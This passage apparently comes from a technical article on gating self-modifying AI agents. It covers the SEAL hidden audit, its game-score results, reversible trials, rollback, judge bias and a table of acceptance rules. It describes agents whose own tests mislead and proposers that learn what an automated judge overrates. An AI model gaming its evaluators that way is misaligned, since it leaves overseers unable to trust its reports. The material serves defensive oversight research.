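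Their remedy, SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a hidden audit. The system plays both the incumbent and the candidate in fixed games that the agent can't see. With average audit scores $b$ for the incumbent and $c$ for the candidate, it accepts the candidate if

$$c\ge b-\max(\delta_{\min},\rho|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set the tolerated loss. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the candidate. After a rejection, the system keeps the old program and its tests. The rule blocks clear declines but doesn't require evidence of a gain, so small losses could still accumulate.

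In the game Breakout, SEAL ended with higher average scores than the unprotected loop for all six models tested. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the agent was told its audit scores, the results were lower for five models and the same for the sixth. These are averages of three runs, some of which varied widely. In three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one.

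A smaller experiment with an equal number of proposals suggests that much of the benefit came from keeping the old program after a failed test. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. The hidden audit added only 1.5 points over the simpler gate.

The audit can also be wrong. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the score in the separate evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. SEAL's audit uses game scores, so these results don't show how well it would work with a learned judge. For a task without an exact score, the hidden audit would need human labels, which the developer may not have.

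### A limited, reversible trial

If neither labels nor exact checks can show whether the new version is better than the incumbent, a person may approve a trial on a small share of requests. The trial should have a fixed end date and exclude actions that can't be undone, such as issuing refunds. It can supply the missing labels if the incumbent also runs on a random sample of the same tasks and raters score both sets of outputs.

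The old version has to remain available. When Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, their agent's behaviour returned to normal, within the usual variation between runs. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write a replacement to undo the change, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 points lower than random variation would explain.

Even a perfect restoration can't change what users have already received. Wang and Qi's changes altered 17% of outcomes, but the average barely moved because 18 results went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail. If a candidate with the same effect handled 5% of requests, it would alter less than 1% of all outcomes.

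Wang and Qi let a change run without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and measured the judge's agreement with a trusted check. If the judge's model or settings change, they treat the old measurement as missing. They don't set a universal minimum for the agreement. Showing that a judge wrongly approves at most 5% of failures would take about 59 separate failed tasks with no wrong approvals.

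### The case against always refusing

In some loops, accepting candidates on raw scores would work better than always refusing them. Suppose half the proposer's candidates gain 2 points, half lose 2, and the judge scores every change 4 points too high. A gate that requires the uncorrected lower bound to be above zero would accept nearly all the good candidates and about 56% of the harmful ones. The system would improve by about 0.4 points per candidate, compared with zero if the gate always refused.

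If only one candidate in ten is good, the same gate makes the system worse by 0.8 points per candidate. It does better than refusing only when more than about 36% of candidates are good, and a developer without labels can't tell whether they are. The advantage can also disappear as the proposer learns what the judge overrates. If half the candidates are good and the judge's overstatement is 6 points, the gate accepts 97% of harmful candidates, and the average improvement is close to zero.

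Refusal can also cause people to bypass the gate. An operator who sees it refuse every candidate for a month has a good reason to switch it off, and the loop would then run on raw scores. None of these studies measured how often this happens. A refusal is easier to act on if it lists the missing evidence and the cost of getting it. The developer can also set aside a fixed labelling budget for refused candidates and require a named person to approve and log any override.

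The table assumes that the developer has saved the old version and that candidates also meet any fixed safety requirements.

| State of the correction | Permitted action | What restores the normal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for this judge, these tasks and both versions | Accept if the corrected lower bound exceeds the margin | Nothing further |
| No human labels | Keep the incumbent, accept only what exact checks establish, or run a trial with human approval | A random sample of tasks with labels for both versions |
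| Too few labels for a reliable correction | Use an exact paired test on the human labels, otherwise keep the incumbent | More labels, with the number fixed in advance |
| Judge near chance | Ignore the judge and decide on human labels alone | A better judge with its own correction |
| Failed transport test | Keep the incumbent and do not use the old correction, even for a ranking | Labels for both versions on the same tasks |
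| Expired because the judge changed, or an anchor alarm | Suspend acceptance | New judge scores on the stored outputs if their labels are still independent, otherwise new labels |
| Expired because the tasks or outputs changed | Keep the incumbent, or run a trial with human approval | New labels for both versions |
| Broken labelling or scoring software | Stop all acceptances and review those made since the last successful check | Repaired software, checked labels and a new estimate of the bias |
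| Only an assumed maximum bias | Report the bounds to a reviewer but do not accept automatically | Human labels that measure the bias |
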